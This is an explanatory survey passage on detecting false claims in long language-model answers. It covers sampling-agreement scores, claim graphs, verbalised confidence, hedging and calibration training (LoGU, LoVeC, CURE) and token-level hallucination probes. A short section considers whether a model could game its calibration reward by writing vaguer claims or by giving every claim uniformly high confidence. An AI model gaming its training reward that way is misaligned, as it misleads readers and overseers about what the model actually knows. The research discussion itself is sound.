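The three scores mostly differ because of the last two samples, which don't give a number of Grammys. The entailment score counts these samples almost as evidence against the claim, while the non-contradiction score counts them almost as evidence for it. The ratio gives them 0.25 and 0.75, even though the NLI model classifies both as neutral. That difference comes from entailment and contradiction probabilities of a few hundredths, which mean very little.

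Let $t$ be the chance that a new biography gives a number of Grammys at all, and $v$ the chance that the number is then 20. If the NLI model is accurate, the average entailment approaches $tv$ as the number of samples grows, and the average non-contradiction approaches $1-t(1-v)$. Only $v$ reflects the generating model's uncertainty about the fact. Suppose the generating model mentions another, true claim in only one biography out of five but always gets it right. That claim's entailment score would be about 0.20, much the same as for the false claim about the Grammys, while its non-contradiction score would be close to 1.

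Bouchard and colleagues found that entailment ranked claims better than the other two formulas for every model and set of prompts they tested, despite non-contradiction's apparent advantage. For the Gemini 2.5 Flash biographies, the AUROC was 0.79 for entailment, 0.77 for the ratio and 0.72 for non-contradiction. This is probably because other samples seldom contradict an invented detail. If a model makes up a minor award in one biography, the others leave it out, so non-contradiction gives the invented award almost full confidence.

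Responses also very often omit a claim that other responses make. In those biographies, each response had about 22 claims, and all the responses to a prompt together had about 66 different ones, so the average claim appeared in only about a third of the responses.

### Finding the closest match in each sample

NLI models can have trouble finding one relevant detail in a long text. Another method therefore splits the samples too, compares the claim with each piece, and keeps the best match from each sample:

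$$c(s)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ \max_{s'\in y_j}\ \eta(s',s)$$

Here $s'$ stands for a sentence or claim in the sample. Taking the best match can miss support that is spread over two sentences, and it doesn't work when $\eta$ measures non-contradiction. Nearly every biography has some sentence that is irrelevant to the claim and so doesn't contradict it, which puts the best match close to 1 whether the claim is true or not. In the tests by Bouchard and colleagues, this combination had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.60.

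Bouchard and colleagues matched only sentences, because matching claims with claims would have taken about 6,250 comparisons per response. On biographies, the best matching score was 0.02 to 0.08 below the best score from direct comparison for all five models. In science and geography, the two scores differed by no more than about 0.02. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, comparing sentences with sentences instead of with whole biographies helped slightly. Their biographies averaged over 200 words, while those of Bouchard and colleagues averaged fewer than 100, so matching may have improved the NLI model's judgments less on the shorter texts.

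### A graph of claims and responses

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, use the connections between claims as well. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes several responses, and a language model splits them into claims.
2. The language model merges the lists and drops any claim that an earlier one already covers.
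3. It draws a line between a response and a claim if the response entails the claim.
4. A program computes how central each claim is in the resulting graph.

The number of lines from a claim is just the number of responses that support it. Closeness, the measure that worked best for Jiang and colleagues, uses the distances from the claim to everything else in the graph. In the version that Bouchard and colleagues use, with $m$ responses and $k$ claims, it is

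$$\text{closeness}(s)=\frac{m+2(k-1)}{\sum_{u\neq s}d(s,u)}$$

where $d(s,u)$ is the number of lines on the shortest path between $s$ and $u$. The numerator is the smallest total distance possible, so a claim that every response supports scores 1. Here is an invented example with three biographies and four claims:

| Claim | Biographies that support it | Share | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is a singer | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
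| She was born in 1958 | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| She was born in Bay City | 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| She has won 20 Grammys | 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

The claim about the Grammys is one step from the third biography, two from the claim that she is a singer, three from each of the other biographies and four from each of the other claims. These distances add up to 17, and the smallest possible total is 9, so the claim's closeness is 9/17. The claim about Bay City also appears only once, so counting ties the two. Closeness ranks the Bay City claim higher because its biography shares more with the others.

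In tests with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, Jiang and colleagues found that closeness had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.06 higher than counting. They also found that false claims tend to be further from other claims in the graph. But the closeness formula has a weakness: a long response full of invented claims raises the closeness of those claims, because all the claims in one response are only two steps apart.

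Part of the gain probably comes from breaking ties. With yes-or-no judgements on five responses, the share of supporting responses can take only a few values, so many claims tie. Using ten responses makes ties rarer, and it reduced the advantage of closeness for all three models on both sets of prompts. Bouchard and colleagues average NLI probabilities instead of counting yeses, which also leaves few ties, and in their tests the best graph score never beat direct entailment by more than 0.01.

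### Asking about each claim separately

The problem of silence disappears if every sample has to address the claim. One can turn the claim into a question, have the model answer it several times, and measure how well the answers agree:

$$c(s)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\eta(a_0,a_j)$$

Here $a_0,\dots,a_m$ are the model's answers to the question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use semantic entropy instead of this average. They point out that having the model rewrite each sentence of a biography would not work, because the new sentence might be about the person's family when the original was about their profession, so the entropy would measure the model's uncertainty about which fact to state next.

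In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but no extensive biographies online. A program extracted 150 claims, which the researchers labelled by hand as true or false. The program reconstructed questions that each claim might have answered, and measured the claim's uncertainty by the semantic entropy of the model's answers. Hand labels avoid many of the problems with automatic checkers, but 150 claims are too few to detect small differences between methods.

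### A comparison on the same claims

Bouchard and colleagues compared these methods on the same responses. They used 500 biography prompts and 100 prompts each for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Five models wrote an original response and ten samples for every prompt. For the question-based scores, the models answered one question about each claim six times.

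Gemini 2.5 Flash split all the texts into claims and labelled each claim by comparing it with the relevant Wikipedia article. Because it had also written some of the texts, GPT-4o relabelled 400 sampled claims from each of four models. The two labellers agreed on 89% to 92% of these claims, and no more often on Gemini 2.5 Flash's texts than on GPT-4o's. This is some evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels were not biased towards its own texts, though both labellers could make the same mistakes.

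The table gives the AUROC of the best score from each method. "Science" includes the prompts about mountains.

| Model | Direct, biographies | Graph, biographies | Questions, biographies | Direct, science | Graph, science | Questions, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
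| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Direct entailment had the highest AUROC in three of the ten combinations of model and prompts, by the paper's count. (The paper's summary table shows only two wins because one GPT-4o figure differs slightly from the detailed results.) Graph scores had the highest AUROC in the other seven, but direct entailment was within 0.01 of them. The graph figures are for the best of five measures, chosen after the results were known, which could explain part of this small lead. Direct entailment had the highest area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of ranking, in all ten combinations.

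The scores worked less well as probabilities. Most claim-level scores had a calibration error above 0.1, and three of the graph measures had errors consistently above 0.6.

Bouchard and colleagues also report that a threshold chosen on one set of prompts works almost as well on the other. They judge thresholds by the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted claims that are correct with the share of correct claims that are accepted. On Llama 4 Maverick's biographies, direct entailment had an F1 of 0.84 with a threshold chosen on biographies and 0.81 with one chosen on the science prompts. However, the transferred threshold was no better by this measure than accepting every claim, which would also give an F1 of about 0.81 because 69% of the claims were correct.

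### Why questions suit larger units

Bouchard and colleagues attribute the weak results of question-based scoring to the small size of the claims. In the earlier example of Katherine Ryan, a question about her professions suits the full sentence, which lists all five, but not the claim that she was an actor. "Who worked as an actor?" doesn't suit the claim either, because it has thousands of correct answers. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" gives the answer away, so agreement among the replies shows little. Farquhar and colleagues probably got better results with questions because they used larger units, each containing several atomic claims.

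The results for sentences fit this explanation. Questions gave a higher AUROC for sentences than for claims in seven of the ten combinations, even though the other methods ranked sentences less accurately than claims. But size may not be the only reason, because each sentence had two questions and each claim had only one. Bakman and colleagues found that extra questions help.

Like semantic entropy, the formula above never compares the new answers with the claim, so it can give a false claim full confidence. Checking whether the answers match the claim might improve the results for small claims as well.

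### The number and cost of samples

Bouchard and colleagues found that, for direct comparison, going from one sample to three raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07. Beyond five samples, the gains were typically below 0.01. They didn't repeat this test for the graph or question-based scores.

Yes-or-no counting seems to need more samples. When Jiang and colleagues went from five responses to ten, the AUROC of counting rose by 0.02–0.03. Their count produces more ties. It also includes the response that the claim came from, so five responses provide only four independent checks.

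The score of an individual claim can also be unreliable with five samples, even if more samples hardly improve the average AUROC. Suppose a model includes a certain fact in half of its biographies. There is a 19% chance that at most one of five samples contains it, but only a 5% chance that at most two of ten do. Someone who only wants to highlight the most doubtful claims in many texts can probably accept this noise, but it matters more if a decision depends on one claim.

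The samples must also vary enough to be informative. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and Zhang and colleagues found that LUQ did worse at a low temperature because the responses were too similar. Very high temperatures brought little further improvement or made the results worse, perhaps because too few sentences had support in the other samples.

The next table uses Bouchard and colleagues' formulas to calculate the compute needed to score a response with 25 claims in five sentences. The calculations use ten samples, or six answers per question for the question-based scores.

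| Method | Additional calls to a language model | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, claims | 11 | 250 |
| Graph, claims | 31 | 750 |
| Questions, claims | 176 | 125 |
| Direct, sentences | 10 | 50 |
| Closest match, sentences | 10 | 250 |
| Questions, sentences | 65 | 50 |

Some calls take less compute than others, since an answer to a question is much shorter than a biography. Even so, 176 calls are hard to justify for the least accurate method. The graph method takes about three times as much work as direct comparison and improves AUROC by at most 0.01. Bouchard and colleagues recommend direct comparison by default. With five samples instead of ten, it needs only six calls and 125 comparisons.

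### Errors that recur and truths that don't

All these methods assume that models seldom repeat the same mistake. But a model that learned a common misconception in training may state it every time, like the small model mentioned earlier that kept giving the same wrong answer to a mathematics question. In the earlier formulas, $t$ and $v$ are then both close to 1, so all three give the false claim nearly full confidence, and taking more samples doesn't reveal the error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail if a model has learned more false than true information about a subject.

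Direct entailment can also err in the opposite direction, by giving a low score to a claim that is true but obscure. Even if the model has learned the fact, it may leave it out of most responses, because a short biography has room for only a few facts.

AUROC and correlations combine the two kinds of mistake, so they don't show how common each one is. Another result from Bouchard and colleagues allows a rough estimate. In the Gemini 2.5 Flash biographies, 72% of all claims were correct, compared with about 90% of claims in the higher-scoring half. Out of 100 claims, 28 would therefore be false, with about five of those in the higher-scoring half. So nearly one in five false claims had more agreement than the typical claim, though not necessarily support from every sample. Some of those five may be true claims that the labeller marked as false.

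Of the 50 claims in the lower-scoring half, 23 would be false and 27 true. Even a perfect score would put 22 true claims there, because only 28 of the 100 claims are false. The estimate can't show whether the true claims scored low because they are obscure or because the NLI model missed their support.

Repeated errors may explain the lower AUROC in science and geography. For four of the five models, the samples varied slightly less there than in the biographies, relative to the number of claims in a response, so omitted facts are unlikely to be the main explanation. Labelling mistakes could also have lowered the AUROC. To settle the matter, people would have to check by hand the claims labelled false that appear in nearly every sample and the claims labelled true that appear in almost none.

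Most of the tests also favour well-documented subjects. Manakul and colleagues chose their subjects from the longest fifth of the articles in their dataset, and Bouchard and colleagues chose the science and geography topics with the longest Wikipedia articles. Bouchard and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to less-documented topics, where models are more likely to invent details.

There is some evidence on obscure people, but only for whole texts. Zhang and colleagues sorted the subjects of their biographies into five groups by how often each appears in Wikipedia. Biographies of the rarer subjects were generally less accurate and had higher uncertainty, as the basic idea predicts. But this means that a score can do well in a pooled test by distinguishing famous people from obscure ones. The AUROC values of Bouchard and colleagues appear to be pooled over all the texts in each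 set, so agreement may be worse at finding a false claim within a particular biography than a value of 0.79 suggests.

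## Can a model state its own confidence claim by claim?

Having a model give its confidence directly would take far less computing than sampling, and there are three ways to do this.

One measure of a model's confidence in a claim is P(True), the probability that the model replies "True" when asked about the claim. Kadavath and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and later researchers have applied it to single sentences and claims. The model can also write a confidence score beside each statement, such as 7 out of 10, or put its doubt into words, as in "I believe Madonna has won 20 Grammys" or "I'm not sure how many Grammys she has won".

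When a model writes its confidence as a number from 0 to 10, many claims get the same score. Phrases like "I believe" suit readers best, but they are hard for a program to use because they don't stand for fixed probabilities.

### Models without special training

In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested P(True) and written numbers on sentences by Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model from 2024. GPT-4o graded each sentence's accuracy from 0 to 10 against Wikipedia pages or search results. The researchers compared these grades with the confidence scores by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the sentences in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On biographies, the correlation was 0.17 for P(True) and 0.11 for written numbers, compared with 0.64 for LUQ, the sampling method described earlier, which has the same first author. On biographies by Google's Gemma-2-9B, the correlation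 was higher for both P(True) (0.31) and written numbers (0.40), but still below LUQ's 0.69.

The main problem is overconfidence. If a model gives 9 out of 10 to nearly every sentence, the scores can't separate true sentences from false ones. In the SALT tests, token probabilities ranked units better than stated confidence did.

A low calibration error can hide this problem. When Llama-3-8B added scores to text on a wide range of topics, its calibration error was only 0.06, but the rank correlation was 0.09. On biographies, where this model makes more mistakes, the error was 0.24 and the correlation 0.01. As in the Madonna table, flat scores look well calibrated if they match the average accuracy.

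Whether the model sees the claim in context probably also matters. The surrounding passage shows who a pronoun like "he" refers to, but a false statement in it can make later ones look plausible, as in the earlier example of the painter. Zhang and colleagues always supplied the passage, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

In a related test, the researchers used models they had trained to score sentences in order. Hiding the scores of earlier sentences lowered the rank correlation from 0.57 to 0.43 for one version and from 0.60 to 0.52 for another. The researchers suggest that the earlier scores help the model focus on the current sentence. However, both versions had learned from text that included such scores, so the correlation may have dropped simply because the input was unfamiliar without them.

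### How often do models admit doubt in words?

*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for how well models express uncertainty in words. It has about 4,000 long-answer questions about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Each question lists the facts to include, such as a film's director and release date, so that every model has to cover the same facts. Each fact also has its own short question, and if a model answers that question wrong five times out of five, the fact counts as unknown to that model. The model then writes the long answer, having been told to express uncertainty wherever it is unsure, and GPT-4o sorts the facts into correct, incorrect and uncertain.

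The ten models, all from 2023 and 2024, hardly ever followed the instruction. In long answers, they hedged on only 0.8% to 6.0% of the facts they didn't know, and stated most of the others incorrectly. GPT-4 had the highest rate, 6.0%, but the published rates imply that it also hedged on about 7% of the facts it did know. Of Llama-3-8B's hedges, 41% were on facts it didn't know, but such facts made up about 38% of the total, so random hedging would have done nearly as well.

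The definition of a known fact is generous, because one correct answer in five attempts is enough. A fact that a model gets right 30% of the time has an 83% chance of counting as known, even though a hedge would be sensible. This may make the hedges look worse than they are, but it doesn't explain the confident statements about facts that the model got wrong every time.

### Training a model to hedge

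Since an instruction to hedge has so little effect, researchers have turned to training. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, by Band, Li and colleagues (2024), a reader uses a model's text to give a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if these forecasts are calibrated. For example, a biography might read "I'm about 70% sure that Madonna was born in Bay City". A reader who is asked for her birthplace would then give Bay City a probability of 0.7, and answers given that probability should be right about 70% of the time. The training uses reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce text that earns a high reward, and the reward depends on the reader's forecasts.

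This definition works for any wording, but it depends on the reader. If one person takes "I believe" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 90%, the same text can't be calibrated for both. The definition also doesn't require the text to be informative. Readers who learn nothing from the text can still make calibrated forecasts if they know how often such answers are right. A good training reward must therefore favour forecasts that are informative as well as calibrated.

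Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, chose a simpler target, in which the model either states a claim or admits that it is unsure. The training works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer, and GPT-4o splits it into claims and checks them.
2. GPT-4o turns some of the false claims into admissions such as "I am not sure when she was born" and reassembles the text. The model learns to imitate these texts.
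3. GPT-4o also makes bad versions, which hedge on true claims and leave the false ones alone. The model then learns to prefer the good version to the original and the original to the bad one. This step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better of two texts relative to the worse one.

The table shows the average number of claims in a biography by Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023:

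| Claims | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| Incorrect | 27.9 | 6.5 |
| Hedged | – | 6.3 |

The share of correct claims among those stated firmly rose from 39% to 65%. But only 6.3 claims were hedged, while the number of false claims fell by 21. The trained model dropped most of the false claims, along with five correct ones, so much of the improvement came from writing less. On two other sets of questions, the total number of claims changed little, but the trained model still stated fewer correct claims, for instance 21.8 instead of 28.4 on LongFact.

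UNCLE shows the same trade-off. After training on long answers with this method, Llama-3-8B hedged on 41% of the facts it didn't know, up from 1%, but the share of known facts it stated correctly fell from 82% to 58%. If correct statements of known facts and hedges on unknown ones count equally, the share of facts handled well rose only from 50.7% to 51.1%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a false statement is than a missing one. The hedges did become more informative, since by the published rates the trained model hedged on about 17% of the facts it knew, compared with 41% of those it didn't.

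### A reward for honest numbers

LoVeC, the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains a model to write a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. Let $c$ be the score divided by 10 and $f$ the accuracy of the sentence, where 1 is right and 0 is wrong. Apart from rescaling and averaging over sentences, the reward is

$$r(c,f)=f\log c+(1-f)\log(1-c)$$

A right sentence earns $\log c$ and a wrong one earns $\log(1-c)$. All the values are negative, and values closer to zero are better:

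| Confidence | Right sentence | Wrong sentence | Average if 60% are right | Average if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.98 | −0.33 |
| 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 | −0.55 |

A confidence of 0.9 does better when a sentence is right, but the penalty is severe when it is wrong. If 60% of such sentences are right, a confidence of 0.6 gives the better average, and if 90% are right, 0.9 does. This holds for every probability. If a sentence has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $p\log c+(1-p)\log(1-c)$, and its derivative with respect to $c$ is

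$$\frac{p}{c}-\frac{1-p}{1-c}$$

The derivative is positive when $c$ is below $p$, zero when they are equal, and negative when $c$ is above $p$. The expected reward is therefore highest when the model reports $p$.

A plausible reward can still encourage exaggerated confidence. For example, $1-|f-c|$ also favours scores close to the truth, but for a sentence with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.52 at a confidence of 0.6 and 0.60 at a confidence of 1. When Zhang and colleagues tried this kind of reward, the calibration error was 0.108, compared with 0.025 for the logarithmic reward. A reward based on the squared difference, which favours honest scores as the logarithmic one does, gave 0.087.

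Unlike the formula, the published code raises the rescaled reward to the power of 1.5. For right-or-wrong sentences, this moves the best confidence from 0.6 to about 0.61 and from 0.9 to about 0.92, which hardly matters when confidence is given in whole numbers. The code also adds a small bonus for accurate sentences.

The training has two versions. In the first, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of texts that have the same sentences but different scores. The preferred text has the fact-checker's scores, and the other has different scores chosen at random.

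### Tagging its own text and tagging fixed text

In free-form tagging, as Zhang and colleagues call it, the model writes an answer and scores its own sentences as it goes. People would normally use the method this way, but each model writes a different text, and some texts may be easier to score. In iterative tagging, the untrained model writes the answer and the trained model only adds the scores, one sentence at a time, so every method scores the same text.

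Both versions learned from WildHallu, a set of topics from real chatbot conversations. The tests used other topics from WildHallu, as well as biographies and PopQA, which covers people, cities, films and companies. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on fixed text, with the rank correlation first and the calibration error second:

| Method | WildHallu | Biographies | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written number, untrained | 0.134 / 0.221 | 0.108 / 0.253 | 0.183 / 0.221 |
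| P(True), untrained | 0.158 / 0.236 | 0.173 / 0.286 | 0.231 / 0.243 |
| P(True), trained | 0.475 / 0.195 | 0.398 / 0.217 | 0.422 / 0.120 |
| LUQ | 0.568 / 0.215 | 0.638 / 0.295 | 0.625 / 0.232 |
| LoVeC, imitation only | 0.511 / 0.152 | 0.560 / 0.258 | 0.527 / 0.259 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.570 / 0.025 | 0.647 / 0.042 | 0.628 / 0.062 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.604 / 0.050 | 0.656 / 0.073 | 0.631 / 0.017 |

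When the models scored their own text, the correlations for GRPO and DPO were between 0.62 and 0.69.

LoVeC has a much lower calibration error than LUQ but ranks sentences only slightly better. The calibration comparison is somewhat unfair, because LoVeC learned from thousands of fact-checked answers and LUQ used none. Rescaling LUQ's scores with some of the same labels would probably have narrowed the gap.

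The stronger argument for LoVeC is speed. It is faster than sampling because it writes the answer and the scores in a single pass. The reported speed-up is 20 times in the abstract and 10 to 20 times in an appendix. These figures exclude training, which requires the model's weights and fact-checked examples, so LoVeC is worth training only if the model will write a lot of text.

LoVeC scores whole sentences, so it can't show which detail in a sentence is wrong. Zhang and colleagues include an answer about *Daubert*, the US Supreme Court case on expert testimony. One sentence falsely claims that the task of evaluating such evidence passed to a court-appointed panel of scientific advisers, but it has a score of 8. A later sentence correctly gives the role to the trial judge and has a score of 10. The contradiction apparently didn't affect the first score, which the model had already written.

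### CURE: listing claims before answering

CURE, which appeared in April 2026, has the model consider its doubts before it writes the answer. In this method, by Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, the model first reasons about what it could include and then lists individual claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A program removes the claims below 0.8, and the model writes the answer from the rest, with the confidence after each claim. The training has three stages:

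1. The model imitates about 3,000 examples of this format, in which another model has corrected the confidences after a fact-check. It then practises writing claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with its reasoning.
2. DPO improves the confidences. Each pair of texts has the same claims, but one text has corrected confidences.
3. GRPO improves accuracy. A correct claim earns 0.4 and an incorrect one loses 0.6, so including a claim pays only if it is more than 60% likely to be correct. This stage ignores the words and numbers that express confidence, so as not to undo the second stage.

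For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. On FactBench, a set of questions that often lead to errors, CURE reached 84.4%, compared with 77.1% for a method that trains only for accuracy. The AUROC on FactBench rose from 0.563 after imitation to 0.605 after the first stage, 0.648 after the second and 0.667 after the third.

On biographies, CURE's AUROC was 0.676, slightly below the 0.691 from the untrained model's token probabilities. Liu and Wang attribute the untrained model's better results to its uniformly low confidence. That might explain a low calibration error, but giving every claim a similar score doesn't raise the AUROC. The two models also wrote different claims, and the untrained model's errors may have been easier to detect.

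It is also unclear how much of the gain in accuracy comes from leaving claims out. For biographies by Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, the paper reports an accuracy of 24.6% and a calibration error of 0.256. If every claim had a confidence of at least 0.8, the calibration error would be at least 0.55, so the two figures can't both describe only the claims that were kept.

The separate stages seem to help. When Liu and Wang rewarded accuracy and good confidence scores together, accuracy was almost as high (83.9% on FactBench), but the AUROC was at most 0.62. About 95% of the confidence scores were above 0.9. As the model improved, most of its claims became correct, so it lost little reward by giving every claim a high score.

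LoVeC avoided this problem even though one version used GRPO for everything. Its accuracy bonus is small, and the share of correct sentences hardly changed. This can't be the whole explanation, because CURE's confidences also didn't improve when GRPO trained only the confidences. The two methods also use different reward formulas and score units of different sizes.

### Does the model learn what it knows?

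A model could earn a good reward without any access to its own knowledge, by learning that dates, figures and statements about obscure people are often wrong.

The LoGU experiments include a test of whether training teaches a model to recognise gaps in its own knowledge. If it does, another model's errors should be a poor guide. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on hedges that marked the errors of Mistral-7B instead of its own. The share of correct firm claims in biographies rose from 51.9% to 69.2%, compared with 71.4% when Llama-3-8B learned from its own errors. Its own errors gave better results on all three sets of questions, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that training has to reflect what the particular model knows. But training on Mistral-7B's errors still gave nearly nine-tenths of the improvement on biographies. Most of what the model learned must therefore apply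 to both models, either because it is a general sense of risk or because the two models know much the same facts.

LoVeC's results are also ambiguous. Averaging its confidence scores with LUQ's raised the rank correlation by 0.02 to 0.08 over the better of the two, so LoVeC's scores contain information that LUQ's sampling misses. That information could well be general knowledge of which statements tend to be false. Testing how well the scores rank claims within single texts would help to rule out the possibility that they only pick out risky topics. The published results instead pool sentences from many texts or average them over whole passages.

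### Does it become vaguer to score well?

The logarithmic reward favours sentences whose accuracy is easy to predict. With honest confidence scores, a sentence with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of −0.67, and one with a 99% chance receives −0.06. A model that writes its own text could therefore increase its reward by replacing "born in 1958" with "born in the twentieth century".

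Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. Answers averaged 131 to 134 words after training with GRPO or DPO, compared with 134 before, and accuracy and vocabulary stayed much the same. However, a sentence can become vaguer without getting shorter, and none of their measures counts specific details. Using fixed text avoids this problem because the model can't change the sentences.

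CURE uses examples to teach a model to make vaguer claims. One of the demonstrations used to create its training data is about the Haymarket Riot, a violent labour protest in Chicago in 1886. It assigns a confidence of 0.4 to the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before, and 0.95 to the claim that they killed several. With a threshold of 0.8, only the second claim remains. The vaguer claim is reasonable when the number is in doubt, but a score based only on accuracy would give credit for it even when the model could have given the correct number. Liu and Wang therefore also tested CURE on questions with lists of reference facts, and report no large loss of coverage compared with the model before CURE training.

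Hedges can also be too vague to show which claims are uncertain. In LoGU, models that were only instructed to hedge tended to write that they had no detailed information about a person's early life. After training, their hedges were more often about specific details, such as a date of birth.

### Unfamiliar topics

LoVeC ranked sentences at least as well on biographies and PopQA as on the kind of topics it was trained on, but its calibration was less dependable. For Gemma-2-9B, the DPO version's calibration error rose from 0.013 on WildHallu to 0.132 on PopQA, and the GRPO version's rose from 0.056 to 0.181, above LUQ's 0.151. Thresholds may therefore carry over poorly here too. On the short questions of TriviaQA, the two versions had an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.50 for written numbers from an untrained model, 0.73 for sampling, and 0.86 for a method trained on TriviaQA.

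LoGU also improved answers to ambiguous questions from a dataset not used in training. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unhedged claims that were correct rose from 78% to 87%. But only 55% of the hedges were about facts the model couldn't supply when asked directly, so by that measure nearly half were unnecessary.

The length of the training answers also matters. In the UNCLE experiments, Llama-3-8B hedged on 13% of unknown facts in long answers after training on short ones, compared with 41% after training on long ones. Training on long answers carried over to short ones, where the model hedged on 71% of unknown facts.

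Most of these tests cover encyclopaedic facts about people, places and things, similar to those in the training data. Specialist reports and events after the model's training would be a harder test, because the model is less likely to have learned which of its statements about them are probably wrong.

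## Can false details be detected while the text is being written?

Most of the scores described so far are computed after the text, or at least the sentence, is finished. By then a reader may have seen the false detail, and the model may have based later text on it. A detector that runs during writing has to score each token as it appears, so it needs training labels on tokens or spans.

Claims don't provide such labels, because a splitter extracts them only after the sentence is finished and usually rewords them. A name, date, quantity or citation has a clear start and end in the text, and an error in it often can't be noticed before its last token. Obeso and colleagues therefore label these spans. In a set of answers by Llama-3.1-8B, half of the spans had at most five tokens, and nine in ten had at most 13.

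### A probe on one late layer

The labels come from a model with web search, as described earlier. Every token in a false span counts as false, and every token outside the labelled spans counts as correct. The simpler of the two detectors is a linear probe, which reads the model's internal state $\mathbf{h}_i$ at token $i$, from a single layer about 95% of the way through the model:

$$p_i=\sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}_i+b)$$

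Training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. Here a high score means the token probably belongs to a false detail. The probe takes almost no extra time and leaves the text unchanged.

The second detector also adapts the model, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to add small trainable matrices to the layers before the probe. Training these matrices can make false details easier to separate from true ones, but it can also change the model's writing, because the same layers produce the text. Without a safeguard, the adapted Llama-3.1-8B won only 36% of comparisons with the original model, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. When Obeso and colleagues penalised differences between the two models' token probabilities, the adapted model won 53% of comparisons and scored 71.2% on MMLU.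 With this penalty, the detector's AUROC on LongFact was 0.890, compared with 0.894 without it and 0.854 for the linear probe.

The study's main results come from adapted models with a weaker safeguard, and the 8B model's win rate with that safeguard was only 34%. Detection will probably be slightly worse than these results show in models that preserve the quality of the text.

### The loss on "born in 2002"

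Suppose a model writes "born in 2002" and the year is wrong. The whole span is labeled "false", though only "2002" is incorrect. A probe trained to give every token in the span a high score would learn to flag harmless words like "born" and "in".

The training loss therefore has two parts. Let $y_i$ be 1 for a token in a false span and 0 otherwise, and let $y_s$ be the label of span $s$. The loss is

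$$(1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_s \text{BCE}\big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\big)$$

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is $-\log p$ when the label is 1 and $-\log(1-p)$ when it is 0. The first part judges every token, and the second judges only the highest score in each span. Here are invented scores for the four tokens:

| Token | Probe score | Loss if the year is wrong | Loss if the year is right |
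|---|---|---|---|
| born | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| in | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 02 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| **All tokens** | | **6.32** | **2.74** |
| **Highest score only** | 0.9 | **0.11** | **2.30** |

If the year is wrong, the probe has found the error, and the second part gives it almost no penalty. If the year is right, even one high score causes a large penalty, so the probe has to keep all four scores low. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1. The first part lets the probe learn from every token early on, and the second focuses training on the digits later.

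The weight $w_i$ is 10 inside labelled spans and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens are outside them. This weighting also limits the damage when the annotator overlooks a false detail. A high score on such a detail is correct, but training penalises it as a mistake, with only a tenth of the weight given to a mistake inside a labelled span.

### How many false details it finds

The table adds the adapted probe to the earlier results for Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe scores a span by its highest-scoring token. "Found" is the share of false details that the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 10% of correct details.

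| Detector | LongFact AUROC | LongFact found | HealthBench AUROC | HealthBench found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% |
| Adapted probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% |

The probes did as well on HealthBench's medical questions as on LongFact, although the training data included no HealthBench questions. Still, if 20 out of 100 details were false, the adapted probe would flag about 14 of them and miss six. It would also flag eight correct details, so more than a third of its warnings would be wrong.

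The probes also work on text from other models. Obeso and colleagues trained adapted probes on five models and tested each on the answers of the other four. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. The expensive training labels can also be reused across models, since a probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about equally well whether it was trained on that model's answers or on Llama-3.1-8B's. However, running the detector on another model's text takes more computing because a second model has to process every word.

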